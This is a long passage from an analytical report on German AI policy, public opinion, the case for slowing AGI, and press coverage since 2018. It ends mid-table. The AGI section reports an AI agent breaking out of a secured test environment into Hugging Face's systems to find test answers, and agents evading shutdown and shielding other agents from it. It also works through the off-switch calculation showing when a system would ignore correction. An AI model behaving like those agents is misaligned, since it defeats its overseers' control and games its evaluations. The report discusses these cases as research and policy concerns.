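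Politicians and associations can point to broad public agreement that Germany relies too much on foreign AI. Bitkom surveyed 1,003 people between mid-February and mid-March 2026, three months before the American export order. In Bitkom's *Ein Drittel nutzt KI mindestens einmal pro Woche* (2026), 72 percent considered Germany too dependent on the United States for AI, 67 percent said they would like to use an AI from Germany, and 65 percent said the same of one from the EU.

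According to the full report, Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), interviewers read out statements such as "I would like to use an AI from Germany". Bitkom counted respondents as agreeing if they said a statement applied fully or mostly. The survey leaves little doubt that a majority agrees with each statement. It cannot show whether Germans would prefer a German AI to a European one, because 67 and 65 percent are too close and respondents could agree with both.

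The statement also did not mention a higher price or poorer answers, so respondents could agree without accepting either. Among the AI users in the same survey, 71 percent used ChatGPT, 50 percent Google's Gemini and 43 percent Microsoft Copilot. Only 4 percent used Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, and 77 percent had never heard of it. These figures suggest that few people have yet acted on their wish for a European AI, but they don't prove that the wish is insincere, since some users might switch if they knew about Le Chat.

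Companies express the same wish even more strongly. Bitkom's *Zum Digital-Gipfel* (2026), released for the government's annual digital summit on 2 November, reports that 96 percent of companies would prefer to use AI from Germany and that support for American AI has fallen. But European models have few customers, so this preference probably depends on quality and price.

### The government's case for lighter rules

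Chancellor Friedrich Merz's government has accepted much of the industry's argument. In their 2025 coalition agreement, his conservatives and the Social Democrats promised to implement the EU AI Act with little bureaucracy and in a way that favours innovation. In November 2025, at a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin, Germany and France called for a twelve-month delay to the Act's requirements for high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August 2026.

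The case for a delay was largely practical. The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, and technical standards are meant to specify how companies can prove that they meet them. These standards were late, so manufacturers risked paying for tests that would not count. In *KI. Macht. Zukunft* (2025), the chambers of industry and commerce (DIHK) made this point and asked that new duties take effect only after the guidelines and standards have appeared.

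The chambers also object to overlapping laws. A company that puts AI into a machine may have to comply with the AI Act, the GDPR, cybersecurity rules and older rules for the product itself. According to DIHK, these laws sometimes conflict, leave it unclear which authority is responsible and make companies report similar information several times.

Merz's government has also argued for looser data protection. According to *Im Takt der Wirtschaft* (Leisegang 2026), a commentary on the digital rights website netzpolitik.org, the government wants to weaken the GDPR at EU level so that AI providers can train language models on personal data. Bitkom supports such a change because 69 percent of German companies say that data protection rules make it harder to train models on enough good data.

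The government got much of what it wanted on the AI Act. Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 7 May 2026 to weaken some duties for industry and postpone them considerably. They also added a ban on AI applications for making sexualised deepfakes. The resulting law, *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July and also amends the EU's rules on machinery and civil aviation.

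In February 2026, the German government presented a bill to implement the EU's AI Act, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026). KI Bundesverband (2026), an association of AI companies, welcomed the draft because it gives businesses a single point of contact at the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy, but the association asked for changes to avoid bureaucracy and disadvantages for Germany as a business location. Many companies apparently prefer a clear AI Act to none.

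Committees of the Bundesrat (2026), the states' chamber of parliament, objected that the EU's changes would weaken the duty to teach people how to use AI without assigning it to anyone else. They feared that consumers would be poorly prepared, which is awkward for a government that wants more people to use the technology.

The government's arguments justify different amounts of change. Missing standards justify a delay only until the standards exist. Overlapping laws are a reason to merge reporting duties, which legislators can do without reducing protection. Only the claim that strict rules make Germany uncompetitive supports permanently weaker requirements, and the evidence for it is largely what companies tell their own associations. When DIHK asked companies about their digital transformation in 2025, they named time, complexity and money as their biggest difficulties. DIHK also calls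 the price of electricity, which changing the AI Act will not lower, the essential factor in where digital businesses locate.

At the digital summit on 2 November 2026, Merz combined urgency with reassurance. He described AI as a general-purpose technology that would increasingly automate problem-solving in every area of society, but he also said that politics must follow the pace of human life. News reports emphasized different parts of this message. *Bundesregierung wirbt für Tempo im KI-Wettlauf* (2026), from the financial news agency dpa-AFX, opened with his call for more speed in the AI race, while *Merz* (2026), from the regional newspaper Tageblatt, opened with his view that fast technical progress is no reason for haste at any price.

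### Bitkom's president turns to safety

Eight days after the summit, Bitkom published the survey in which 49 percent feared that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, described the result as a call to action, according to IT Finanzmagazin. He blamed "theoretical alarmism" for lost trust, but he also said that numerous security incidents had shown what uncontrolled AI can now do, and that safety must become a focus alongside performance.

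His emphasis had been different in April, when Bitkom presented its spring survey. Wintergerst wanted an open discussion of AI's limits and risks, but also of its enormous possibilities in medicine, education and research, and he wanted to bring the sceptics along. Bitkom's position paper in July went further, listing cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation and loss of control among the dangers that AGI could create or increase. It noted that an Anthropic model had shown in April that it could find thousands of unknown weaknesses in common operating systems and browsers. Wintergerst's later remarks made a concern that Bitkom had already put in writing part of its main public message.

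The spring survey suggests a commercial reason for the change, since 44 percent of people who did not use AI said they lacked trust in it. If safety persuades them to use AI, companies have less reason to treat every new requirement as a burden. The chambers of commerce had come close to this position in 2025, when they said companies need models from outside the EU to be safe, transparent and reliable. A German firm that buys an American model can't inspect how the developer trained it, so requirements on the developer protect the firm.

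Wintergerst's complaint about alarmism has less support. The most common worries in the spring survey were misinformation and a lack of rules and controls (50 percent each), followed by AI gaining too much power (49 percent). Respondents also doubted that their personal data was safe (43 percent) and feared wrong results (41 percent). People can develop most of these worries by using a chatbot or reading about a data leak, without hearing a prediction of extinction. Warnings may have added to the distrust, particularly after the resignations and public appeals of September 2026, but Bitkom has not published evidence that separates the effect of the warnings from that of the incidents.

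Bitkom still has its older concern. Three days after Wintergerst's remarks, it issued a press release, *Digitale Abhängigkeiten gefährden die Handlungsfähigkeit der Wirtschaft* (2026), warning that digital dependence endangers the ability of German business to act.

### Whether Germany can do more than adapt

Critics object that this view treats the course of the technology as fixed, so that citizens can only prepare for it, learn to use it and hope that their employer keeps up. The language of the summit is open to this criticism. Merz spoke of Germany in a "storm of technological transformation", according to Euronews' *Merz* (2026). His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants to make Germany an "AI country" by 2030 and to take people along, as Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026) reports. Talk of taking people along is friendly, but it assumes that someone has already decided where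 the country is going.

Leisegang's objection is political. Merz himself spoke of a huge shift of power and resources, and Leisegang thinks the summit should have discussed how society could shape it. Civil society groups were largely absent, and the effects on work, education, consumers and the environment received little attention. The government's AI task force gave Germany at most 18 months to make the main decisions before it fell behind, a deadline that discourages people from asking whether the country should want something else.

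He also thinks the policy could defeat its own purpose. The government is relying on American models temporarily while it supports the development of German ones, and it spends a fraction of what American companies invest. Looser data protection would also apply to those companies, which have more data and computing power to exploit it. The associations can answer that compliance costs burden small firms most, because a start-up with ten employees can't afford a legal department. Both effects are plausible, and their relative size would depend on the details of the change. Exempting small firms from paperwork would help them catch up, but a general permission to train on personal data would help the market leaders at least as much.

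The industry's main reply is that Germany can shape AI only if it builds AI itself. Bitkom argues that Germany needs its own infrastructure, developers and applications to use the technology according to its own values, and that otherwise the United States or China will largely decide the important questions for it. The same applies to safety, because a country without an AI industry has little influence over how a laboratory in California trains a model or when it decides the model is safe enough to release.

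The reply is partly right, but the EU has more influence than it suggests, because American companies want European customers and must follow European law to serve them. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority got OpenAI to make changes even though Italy had no rival to ChatGPT. But this influence begins when a company offers a product in Europe, so it doesn't extend to models used only internally. The export order of June 2026 also showed that Washington can cut off the supply.

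Having a national industry can also weaken a government's interest in safety rules. In November 2023 the previous German government, under Olaf Scholz, joined France and Italy in opposing binding requirements for the large models on which other AI products are built, and in proposing codes of conduct instead. The most promising European developers of such models at the time were Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, and both had argued against strict regulation of them. The final EU AI Act contained binding duties anyway.

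A government can gain influence over safety more cheaply by employing people who understand the most advanced models. Bitkom itself wants the planned German AI security institute to follow the example of Britain, where the state's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and, by officials' estimates, another 150 people in government work on AI policy. The British institute tests models from American companies, so a country can examine advanced models without winning the race to build them.

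## The view that advanced AI could end humanity and should be slowed

Inspectors may discover that a model is dangerous without knowing how to make it safe. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want companies to stop building more capable systems until they can show that people will stay in control. They fear that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless, and they think it matters little if the company that builds it is American, Chinese or German.

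In January 2026 the business newspaper Handelsblatt devoted two pages to this view. In *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, its journalist Luisa Bomke (2026) interviewed Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, at the DLD technology conference in Munich. Russell co-wrote a textbook that more than 1,500 universities use. Its first edition, from 1994, already ended with a chapter on what would happen if AI research succeeded. He then thought the danger was remote and that researchers would solve the problem along the way. He changed his mind between 2012 and 2014, when he began to see how researchers might reach AGI.

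Russell dislikes being called a sceptic. He told Handelsblatt that someone who keeps nuclear reactors from exploding isn't a sceptic about nuclear power either. The comparison is awkward in Germany, where many people who worried about reactors wanted to close them.

### How people could lose control

The argument starts from AI companies' stated goal of reaching AGI, on which they are spending huge sums. Bitkom also thinks their success is likely enough to plan for.

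Proponents also claim that nobody knows how to control such systems. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, but a language model acquires its behaviour in training, and engineers can't look up its aims among its billions of numbers. Good behaviour in tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour in situations the testers never thought of. In its summary of Russell's Munich talk, DLD's *Stuart Russell* identifies the basic risk as the pursuit of machines superior to people without knowledge of how to control them.

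A harmless aim can become dangerous if the system pursuing it is merely capable and persistent. Kai Stoppel (2026), in *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?*, explained this to readers of the news site ntv with the well-known paperclip thought experiment. In it, a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible acquires metal, energy and factories. Like the badly instructed system in the King Midas argument, it resists being switched off, and it eventually turns resources that people need into paperclips.

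A real case from 2026 followed the same pattern on a small scale. During a test, software from OpenAI broke out of a secured environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the test answers. Several AI agents coordinated the attack, which exploited security flaws, according to Express' *KI-Forscher über „Gefahr, dass KI die Menschheit töte“*, a news agency report from September. Nobody had told the software to attack a company, but hacking was a way to complete its task.

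Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on AI safety at the University of Stuttgart, told the Science Media Center that the incident was an example and not an outlier. He also pointed to experiments in which AI agents got around shutdown commands, protected other agents from being switched off and pursued goals beyond their instructions. These results support the claim that capable systems may resist correction, but they don't show that one could keep resisting a determined effort to stop it. Hagendorff says the damage stays small as long as such systems have little reach.

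The most disputed part of the argument is what happens as AI's reach grows. Russell compares humanity's position with that of chimpanzees, which have no say over their own survival because people are more capable. He also describes how competition could lead people to hand over power without any attack by AI. In his example, one company replaces its chief executive with an AI that has read every news feed in the world and answers a thousand emails in three seconds. Shareholders of rival companies then demand the same, and one chief executive after another has to go.

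Hagendorff considers a sudden takeover unlikely, but he thinks a chain of small incidents is likely, with people giving up a little more control each time. At some point they would lack the time and the technical means to take it back. This account doesn't require a single all-powerful machine, so readers who find the paperclip story absurd can still accept it. It also overlaps with the German Ethics Council's fear that officials will end up approving whatever a computer recommends.

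### Russell's proposal for a machine that accepts correction

Russell thinks the problem can be solved technically, at least in principle, by building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which he wrote with three colleagues, explains why this would help.

Imagine a system that is considering a plan. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the plan is worth +10 to people and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. The system can carry out the plan at once, or it can first let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always recognises a bad plan, the expected values are

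acting at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

letting a person decide = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The system does better by leaving the off switch alone, because the person has information it lacks. If it were certain the plan was good, both options would be worth 10 and it would have no reason to allow correction.

The result depends on how well the person judges the system's plans. If people misjudge a share e of plans, whether good or bad, the value of letting them decide falls to 6 − 10e. Once they are wrong about more than 40 percent of plans, the system does better by ignoring them. A superintelligence might well consider people poor judges of its plans, so the method could fail in the case Russell worries about. He told Handelsblatt that his field has first answers and a theoretical framework, but these are not a finished method for the language models that companies sell today.

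### What they want governments to do

Russell wants companies to prove that a system is safe before they may build it. He concedes that "safe" is hard to define. An aircraft shouldn't hit the ground unless the pilot wants it to, but a general-purpose AI can do harm in countless ways. He therefore proposes red lines that no AI may ever cross, such as copying itself without permission, posing as a human or advising terrorists on biological weapons. In practice, these rules could hold back the most advanced models, because a developer that could not guarantee its system's behaviour would have to wait.

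Asked about a letter that called for a stop to AGI, Russell said it was not meant as a demand for a ban. He said AGI should come only when scientists are convinced that it is safe and the public broadly accepts it. The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement of October 2025 sets the same two conditions but uses the word "prohibition". The two positions differ less than the wording suggests, since a prohibition would apply only until both conditions were met.

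In *Forscher warnt: „Übermenschliche KI würde uns alle töten“* (2025), a German transcript from the Munich media outlet acTVism, the American researcher Nate Soares says that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would end all life on Earth. ntv's *Ex-OpenAI-Forscher fordert Stopp der KI-Entwicklung* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants to shut down AI development almost entirely. He worries most about companies' plans to automate AI research, which could leave people little time to notice and correct mistakes.

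*Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern*, by PauseAI's German campaigners, calls for an international treaty that halts the development of superintelligence until it is safe. It names as one possible model a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which Soares heads. Training a powerful model takes many specialised chips, which are hard to hide, so the draft would have states register and monitor large collections of them. States would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate for GPT-4 (2023). That limit would rule out any successor to today's leading models, and the treaty would work only if the United States and China both accepted inspections.

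Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much less in September 2026. He wanted access for independent observers during training, shared international rules, and a coordinated slowdown in the Western world that would gain one or two years. Hagendorff thought the direction was right but doubted the plan because Amodei made it conditional on the United States extending its lead over China. He said a national arms race was hard to reconcile with a coordinated slowdown.

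Russell also addressed the argument that Germany should have its own advanced models for the sake of independence. He said that whether Europe needs them depends on whether one thinks it must itself develop a technology that could wipe people out. He pointed to AI that predicts protein structures, work that won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and has little to do with AGI. Europe could build specialised systems like these, so slowing AGI need not mean giving up AI, though Germany would still depend on foreign suppliers for general-purpose models.

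### Who holds the view in Germany

The extinction statement of 2023 has the clearest list of names. At least 13 signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gave a German university or research institute as their affiliation:

- Freiburg: Frank Hutter and Abhinav Valada
- Bonn: Sven Behnke and the philosopher Huw Price
- RWTH Aachen: Holger Hoos, Hector Geffner and Ansgar Steland
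- Karlsruhe Institute of Technology: André Platzer
- Saarland University: Joachim Weickert
- TU Berlin: Stefan Tai
- Düsseldorf: Martin Lercher
- Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology: Paul Rainey
- FOM University of Applied Sciences: Stefan Heinemann

Most of them work in computer science or machine learning, so the concern also exists among people who know the technology. Hoos, Geffner and Platzer hold Humboldt professorships, a well-funded award that German universities use to attract leading researchers from abroad. Platzer's institute in Karlsruhe also employs Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who consider extinction scenarios implausible. Götz Neuneck, a physicist who works on arms control, signed as co-chair of the Federation of German Scientists.

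But the list can't show how many German researchers agree, since it leaves out people who declined to sign or never heard of the statement. The signatories agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and did not ask for a pause. Two of them, Torsten Reil and Hoos, want Europe to build more AI. Reil signed as co-head of Helsing, a Munich company that sells AI for military use. Hoos co-founded CLAIRE, a research network that has long campaigned for a large public AI centre in Europe, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

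The prominent supporters of the 2025 superintelligence statement were mostly American or British. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) opens with Prince Harry, the entrepreneur Richard Branson and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among more than 700 early signatories. Germans are easier to find in a separate campaign that autumn, which asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* include Martin Mauve, who directs Düsseldorf's university centre for AI, and Katharina Morik, a co-founder of the Lamarr Institute for machine learning. Lercher signed both this call and the extinction statement.

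Hagendorff has been among the most visible academic supporters of a slowdown. He defended it on national radio in September 2026, in Deutschlandfunk's *Ohne internationale Regulierung wird es superintelligente Maschinen geben, glaubt ein KI-Forscher* (2026). Charlotte Siegmann, co-founder of KIRA, a think tank that studies AI risks, backed the extinction statement's concern in 2023. She told The Decoder that talk of the end of humanity can feel like science fiction, but listed misuse, competition, ignorance, carelessness and the unsolved problem of control as reasons for concern. Novelist Karl Olsberg's thriller *Virtua* (2023) is about losing control of AI.

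The journalist Tanit Koch, a former editor of the tabloid Bild, discusses Russell's warning in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, a column for British readers. She admits to the Rhineland belief that things always work out in the end, and complains that people keep feeding AI without setting any guidelines for it.

The former health minister Karl Lauterbach has warned of a different catastrophe, telling Jochen Gaugele in *Lauterbach* that AI could very soon develop substances that terrorists could use. In that scenario, people remain in control of the AI and use it to kill. Governments could respond without halting development, by restricting model output about dangerous substances and checking who orders laboratory materials. Bitkom also takes such dangers seriously but does not want to slow development.

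The view has less support from churches. Peter Prove signed the extinction statement as director for international affairs at the World Council of Churches in Geneva. The Evangelical Church in Germany belongs to the council, but his signature does not commit the German church to anything.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Russell told Handelsblatt there was a 75 percent chance that the AI investment bubble would burst, because today's systems would not earn enough to justify what companies are spending. He gave a 25 percent chance that technical breakthroughs would come first. He said that outcome would be worse in a way, because the world would then have systems more powerful than people and no means of controlling them. He cited estimates from people in the industry that put the risk of extinction in that case at 10 to 50 percent. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, puts it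 between 5 and 50 percent.

Combining Russell's 25 percent with the industry's range gives

0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5 percent

0.25 × 0.50 = 12.5 percent

A reader who remembers only "50 percent" therefore has an exaggerated idea of what Russell told the newspaper. But the calculation covers only the present boom, and researchers could still reach AGI after a crash. Russell also called the 25 percent a gut feeling. In September, Amodei warned that AI had become better at improving itself since the summer, which makes an estimate from January look low.

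Hagendorff dismisses such figures as false precision. He says that no procedure leads to 10 percent and no data support it. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but humanity has never built a superintelligence. Expert surveys don't solve this problem, because their results can depend on the wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers answered three versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent for two versions and 10 percent for the third.

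Defenders of the estimates reply that governments often act on dangers they can't calculate, such as nuclear war. They also argue that the exact number makes little difference. Safety targets for nuclear reactors typically allow less than one severe core accident in 10,000 years of operation. If the risk from AI is anywhere near 2.5 percent, it far exceeds what Germans would tolerate from a power station.

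This reply works only for someone who already has reason to believe that the risk isn't tiny, because an estimate without a basis can't show that the risk exceeds a threshold. The observed failures of control and the companies' admission that they have no solution are better grounds. Hagendorff rejects the 10 percent figure but still supports a slowdown, so the case for slowing down can be made without such figures.

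### Warnings from people who sell AI

Many Germans distrust the warnings because of who issues them. In its introduction to the comments by Hagendorff and colleagues, the Science Media Center noted that AI companies want publicity for their models and may also want to protect themselves from the consequences of security incidents by warning in advance. Warning that a product might destroy the world also makes it sound extremely powerful, which could attract investors.

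Companies could also profit from regulation. In *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?*, the Weizenbaum-Institut interviewed Sebastian Koth, who studies how digital markets emerge, about why companies would ask for rules that restrict them. Compliance costs weigh most on small firms, so strict rules could protect large companies from new competitors. Amodei's plan would also protect American companies from Chinese ones through export controls on chips.

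These motives are plausible, but they can't explain the whole view. Russell's textbook raised the question two decades before OpenAI existed. The professors in Freiburg and Aachen don't earn more if Anthropic's sales rise. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Campaigners also have interests of their own. Soares, for example, was promoting a book when he gave his interview.

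The alarm also has drawbacks for the companies. According to Express, Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would be ill advised to go public in the middle of this debate. He may have had other reasons for the delay, but he would probably not have given this one if he thought that fear of extinction helped to sell shares.

The industry's commercial interest is a good reason to give less weight to its own estimates, including those Russell cites. It is an even better reason to check the remedies companies propose, because a firm can describe a real danger honestly and still recommend rules that suit it. Germany has few people who could do this. According to Hagendorff, the country has no professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense, and its universities train almost nobody to test models independently.

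## What the German press has emphasised since 2018

Germany has few independent specialists in AI safety, so most people there depend on journalists to explain what could go wrong. Content analyses show that from 2018 to 2021, German journalists treated AI mainly as business news and rarely wrote at length about either ethics or superintelligence. If Germans do worry about data protection and not about extinction, there is therefore little evidence that newspapers caused this before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 by presenting AI as a matter of privacy, work and ethics. Risks became much more prominent in the press after ChatGPT, but the German studies that recorded the change did not separate fears about data from fears about extinction.

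### Business news before ChatGPT

Fischer and Puschmann (2021) covered the longest period, from 2005 to 2020. They examined more than 16,000 articles containing terms such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithms" or "machine learning" from leading German media and specialist blogs. Using the same kind of automated topic search as the MeMo:KI project, they identified 18 topics. According to Kieslich and colleagues, business topics made up 42.5 percent of the coverage, social and political topics 31.5 percent, and technology 26 percent.

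*Ever Heard of Ethical AI?* (Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović, 2022) reports that more than twice as many articles named opportunities as named risks. The opportunities were mostly economic progress and efficiency. The risks included the public's poor understanding of AI, unclear responsibility and opaque systems. About 4 percent of the articles quoted anyone from civil society, so journalists probably did not take their view of AI from privacy campaigners.

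The MeMo:KI count covers a shorter period, 2018 to 2021, but it includes the regional papers that many Germans read. Kieslich and colleagues chose the outlets with the largest market shares, which account for about 56 percent of print readership and 37 percent of online news readership. The technology site Heise supplied 674 of the 4,968 articles, Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ) 380 and Stuttgarter Zeitung 350. The printed national edition of the tabloid BILD supplied only 20.

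The algorithm estimated how much of each article belonged to each topic. A report on a start-up that also discussed discrimination could count 70 percent towards investment and 30 percent towards ethics. Adding up the 25 topics gives these shares for the six groups:

| Group | Share of coverage | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 32.4% | Events, business use of AI, surveys and studies, investment, smart products, photography and image recognition, mobility |
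| Science | 17.7% | Universities, research results, research centres, medicine |
| Politics | 14.7% | Government policy, guidelines and regulation, international competition, military |
| Arts and culture | 10.8% | Fiction, exhibitions, games, creative AI |
| Ethics and society | 10.2% | Ethics, social media, the distant future |
| Technology | 10.0% | Robotics, how AI works, new technologies |

The remaining 4 percent or so belongs to a group of words that the researchers could not interpret clearly.

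Neither data protection nor work formed a separate topic. The German abbreviation for the GDPR is among the typical words of the topic on guidelines and regulation (4.2 percent of the coverage), and many articles in the topic on surveys and studies (5.2 percent) dealt with the labour market. Ethics, with an emphasis on discrimination by algorithms, and social media, including manipulation, each made up 3.8 percent. Even if all four topics count in full towards privacy, work and ethics, they total about 17 percent, compared with 27 percent for the remaining six economic topics.

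Superintelligence fell under the topic "Future AI", which made up 2.7 percent of the coverage. Its typical words include "humanity", "consciousness" and the name of the physicist Stephen Hawking. This topic took up more than half the text in only 27 articles, compared with 31 for ethics, 130 for events and 141 for smart products. Newspapers in these years seldom devoted an article mainly to either ethics or the distant future, so they did not favour ethics by much.

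The count records topics rather than framing, however, so it probably misses some criticism. For example, the researchers may have counted an article warning about facial recognition under photography and image recognition, which they placed under the economy. The missed criticism would have to be extensive to close the gap, and the two-to-one ratio of opportunities to risks in Fischer and Puschmann's larger sample suggests that it wasn't.

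Much of the coverage followed events. It grew when the federal government published its AI strategy in late 2018, shrank when the pandemic began, and recovered in 2021, when the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act. Regional press coverage fell during the pandemic to between a fifth and a third of its peak. Regional papers devoted 12.5 percent of their AI coverage to events such as trade fairs and lectures, and 8.3 percent to universities, which have a local connection. The specialist media devoted 15.6 percent of theirs to smart products.

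Kieslich and colleagues point to earlier research showing that technology journalists rely heavily on press releases and often see their job as explaining new products. This would explain much of the emphasis on business, even if no editor decided to play down the risks. Companies publicise their new products, but they rarely alert the press when, for example, a hiring program starts wrongly rejecting applicants.

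### The government's strategy in four newspapers

In *The making of AI society*, Köstler and Ossewaarde (2021) examined whether newspapers adopted the government's account of AI. They compared 19 government documents with 47 articles from FAZ, Die Welt, taz and Die Zeit, dated March 2018 to November 2019. One researcher coded the texts by hand and the other checked the coding. For each text, they recorded the problem it described, the cause it gave, whether it presented the coming changes as desirable and what it recommended.

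The government presented AI as the key to Germany's future, warned that other countries were ahead and called for immediate action. It also promised an "AI made in Germany" that would be ethical as well as profitable. The newspapers largely accepted the economic part of this message, describing a worldwide race, calling for more investment and treating technical development as social progress. Köstler and Ossewaarde found no significant difference between the conservative papers and the left-leaning taz and Die Zeit, which they had expected to be more critical.

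The journalists were more sceptical about the promise of ethical AI. One FAZ article called trustworthy AI a marketing story made up by industry, and one in Die Zeit argued that ethical decisions are too complex for software. Köstler and Ossewaarde call this the "fig leaf" frame, because it presents talk of ethics as a cover for existing power and commercial interests. Some articles also explained how software for recruitment or policing can repeat old patterns of discrimination. German readers, including those of a business-friendly paper, could therefore find ethical criticism of AI, but it appeared alongside calls to build AI faster.

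Köstler and Ossewaarde's choice of articles favours the economic frame. They searched for articles about the government's strategy and then for ones that combined AI with the words "competition", "participation" or "innovation". A report about a data leak might contain none of these words. They also describe the frames without counting how many articles used each one. The study is good evidence of how newspapers responded to a particular policy, but weaker evidence of what they wrote about AI in general.

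### Who spoke about ChatGPT

After ChatGPT appeared, journalists had a product that readers could try for themselves, and many more people commented on it. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues tested the complaint that business leaders dominated the debate. They collected 905 articles on text-generating AI, published from 1 November 2022 to 1 April 2024 in BILD, Die Welt, Die Zeit, Der Spiegel, Stern, taz, Der Tagesspiegel, Nürnberger Nachrichten, Stuttgarter Zeitung and Rheinische Post. A program found the personal names, and a coder then recorded which people each article quoted and what kind of knowledge they contributed.

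In 689 articles, the researchers counted 1,247 appearances by people who made a statement about the technology. Business accounted for 375 and science for 372, about 30 percent each, so by this measure business did not dominate the debate. Politicians accounted for 12 percent, which is low compared with their share in debates about the pandemic or climate change. Elon Musk appeared 33 times and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 32 times, but most speakers appeared only once.

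Lüders and colleagues also grouped the experts by what they knew, separating people who build AI from scientists who study how it works and people who assess its moral and social consequences. Builders made up about 41 percent of the experts, and most of them worked for AI or software companies. Scientists who study the technology made up only 20 percent.

People who assessed moral and social consequences made up 25 percent of the experts. About half of this group were scientists, and the rest included novelists and consumer advocates. From July to September 2023 it was the largest group of experts, although business people were still the most frequent speakers overall, many of them as users of the technology. This only weakly supports the view that Germans discuss AI as an ethical matter, because the researchers recorded the speakers' type of expertise and not the dangers they had in mind.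 A philosopher in this group might have talked about cheating at school, biased answers or the end of humanity.

A second person coded some of the material, but the two coders agreed too little on the type of expert to support firm conclusions. The search also excluded articles about AI that did not mention language models, so it may have missed some pieces about superintelligence. The team noticed that builders and moral experts briefly displaced users in April 2023, just after the pause letter, but the letter may not have caused the shift.

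### More risk in headlines and pictures

*More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) compares coverage before and after ChatGPT more directly. The study used 589 illustrated articles from Süddeutsche Zeitung, FAZ, Die Welt, taz, Der Spiegel and Die Zeit, all with AI in the headline or subtitle. These contained 818 images, 150 from 2019 and 668 from the twelve months beginning in November 2022. Three coders recorded what each image showed, then identified frames from the image together with its caption and the article's headline, subtitle and teaser. They left out the main text, so the results describe what someone would notice while leafing through the paper.

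In 2019, 47 percent of the images appeared with a reference to opportunities and 26 percent with a reference to risks, close to the ratio Fischer and Puschmann had found. In the year after ChatGPT, the share with opportunities fell to just under 40 percent and the share with risks rose to 39 percent. The fall in opportunities could be due to chance, and the coders agreed less on that category than on the others. The rise in risks is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the papers also published far more about AI, the number of images that appeared with a reference to risks grew from about 39 to about 260.

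The risk category covers the social dangers of hasty or thoughtless use of AI. It does not distinguish a leak of personal data from a loss of human control, so it shows that the press became more worried but not which dangers it was worried about.

The images were mostly unalarming. People made up about 45 percent of the objects in both periods, usually because an article was about a scientist, manager or artist. Robots fell from 16 to 7 percent of the objects, while computers rose from 9 to 13 percent. Nearly all the remaining robots looked human, and critics of press images complain that illustrating AI with such robots encourages apocalyptic fears. But Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found them in only 8 percent of cases where the subject was generative AI such as ChatGPT.

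*Society in charge* lists the ideas about AI, responsibility and ethics that appear in Süddeutsche Zeitung and FAZ. Writers in both papers attributed AI's consequences to human actions. They also thought that people tend to give up responsibility and that responsibility is hard to assign. These ideas resemble the German Ethics Council's view that responsibility stays with people.

The same list includes the ideas that AI could take on a life of its own, against its ethical programming, and that it will increasingly escape control. The list gives no frequencies, so these ideas may have been rare. They still matter for interpreting the other studies, because an article about ethics can also warn about loss of control, and that warning won't be counted if a coder files the whole article under ethics. Some of the apparent German preference for ethics over existential risk may come from categories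 that treat the two as alternatives.

### How often newspapers mentioned the end of humanity

Zai and colleagues counted apocalyptic warnings separately, though not for Germany alone. They took a quality newspaper and a tabloid from each of four countries:

- Germany: Süddeutsche Zeitung and BILD
- Switzerland: Tages-Anzeiger and Blick
- Britain: The Guardian and The Sun
- United States: The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post

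Eleven coders read 2,594 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence and were published between 14 November 2020 and 17 November 2022. They identified at least one frame in 1,588 of them.

Zai and colleagues' "boon and bane" frame has a euphoric version and an apocalyptic one, in which people lose control, machines take power or humanity ends. Earlier researchers had given such stories separate names, such as "Pandora's box" and "Frankenstein's monster". Zai and colleagues combined them because they all either glorify a technology or treat it as a huge threat. The apocalyptic version is therefore broader than existential risk, since an article about machines outdoing people could count even if nobody in it expects extinction.

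An article could contain several frames, and the coders recorded 6,841 in total. Adding up the researchers' counts for the different groups of speakers gives the following distribution:

| What the frame presents | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Practical benefits | 2,044 | 29.9% |
| Scientific and technical uncertainty | 1,182 | 17.3% |
| A euphoric future | 802 | 11.7% |
| Economic gains | 764 | 11.2% |
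| Concrete harm, such as misuse and loss of privacy | 588 | 8.6% |
| Ethics and morality | 588 | 8.6% |
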